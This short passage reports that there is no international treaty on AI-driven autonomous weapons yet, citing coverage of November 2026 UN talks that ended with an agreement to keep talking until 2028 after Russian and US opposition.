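There is no such treaty yet. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that UN talks among 128 countries ended in November 2026 with an agreement to keep talking until 2028, after Russia blocked formal negotiations. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from the United States and Russia weakened the agreement, which leaves open whether any future rules will be legally binding.
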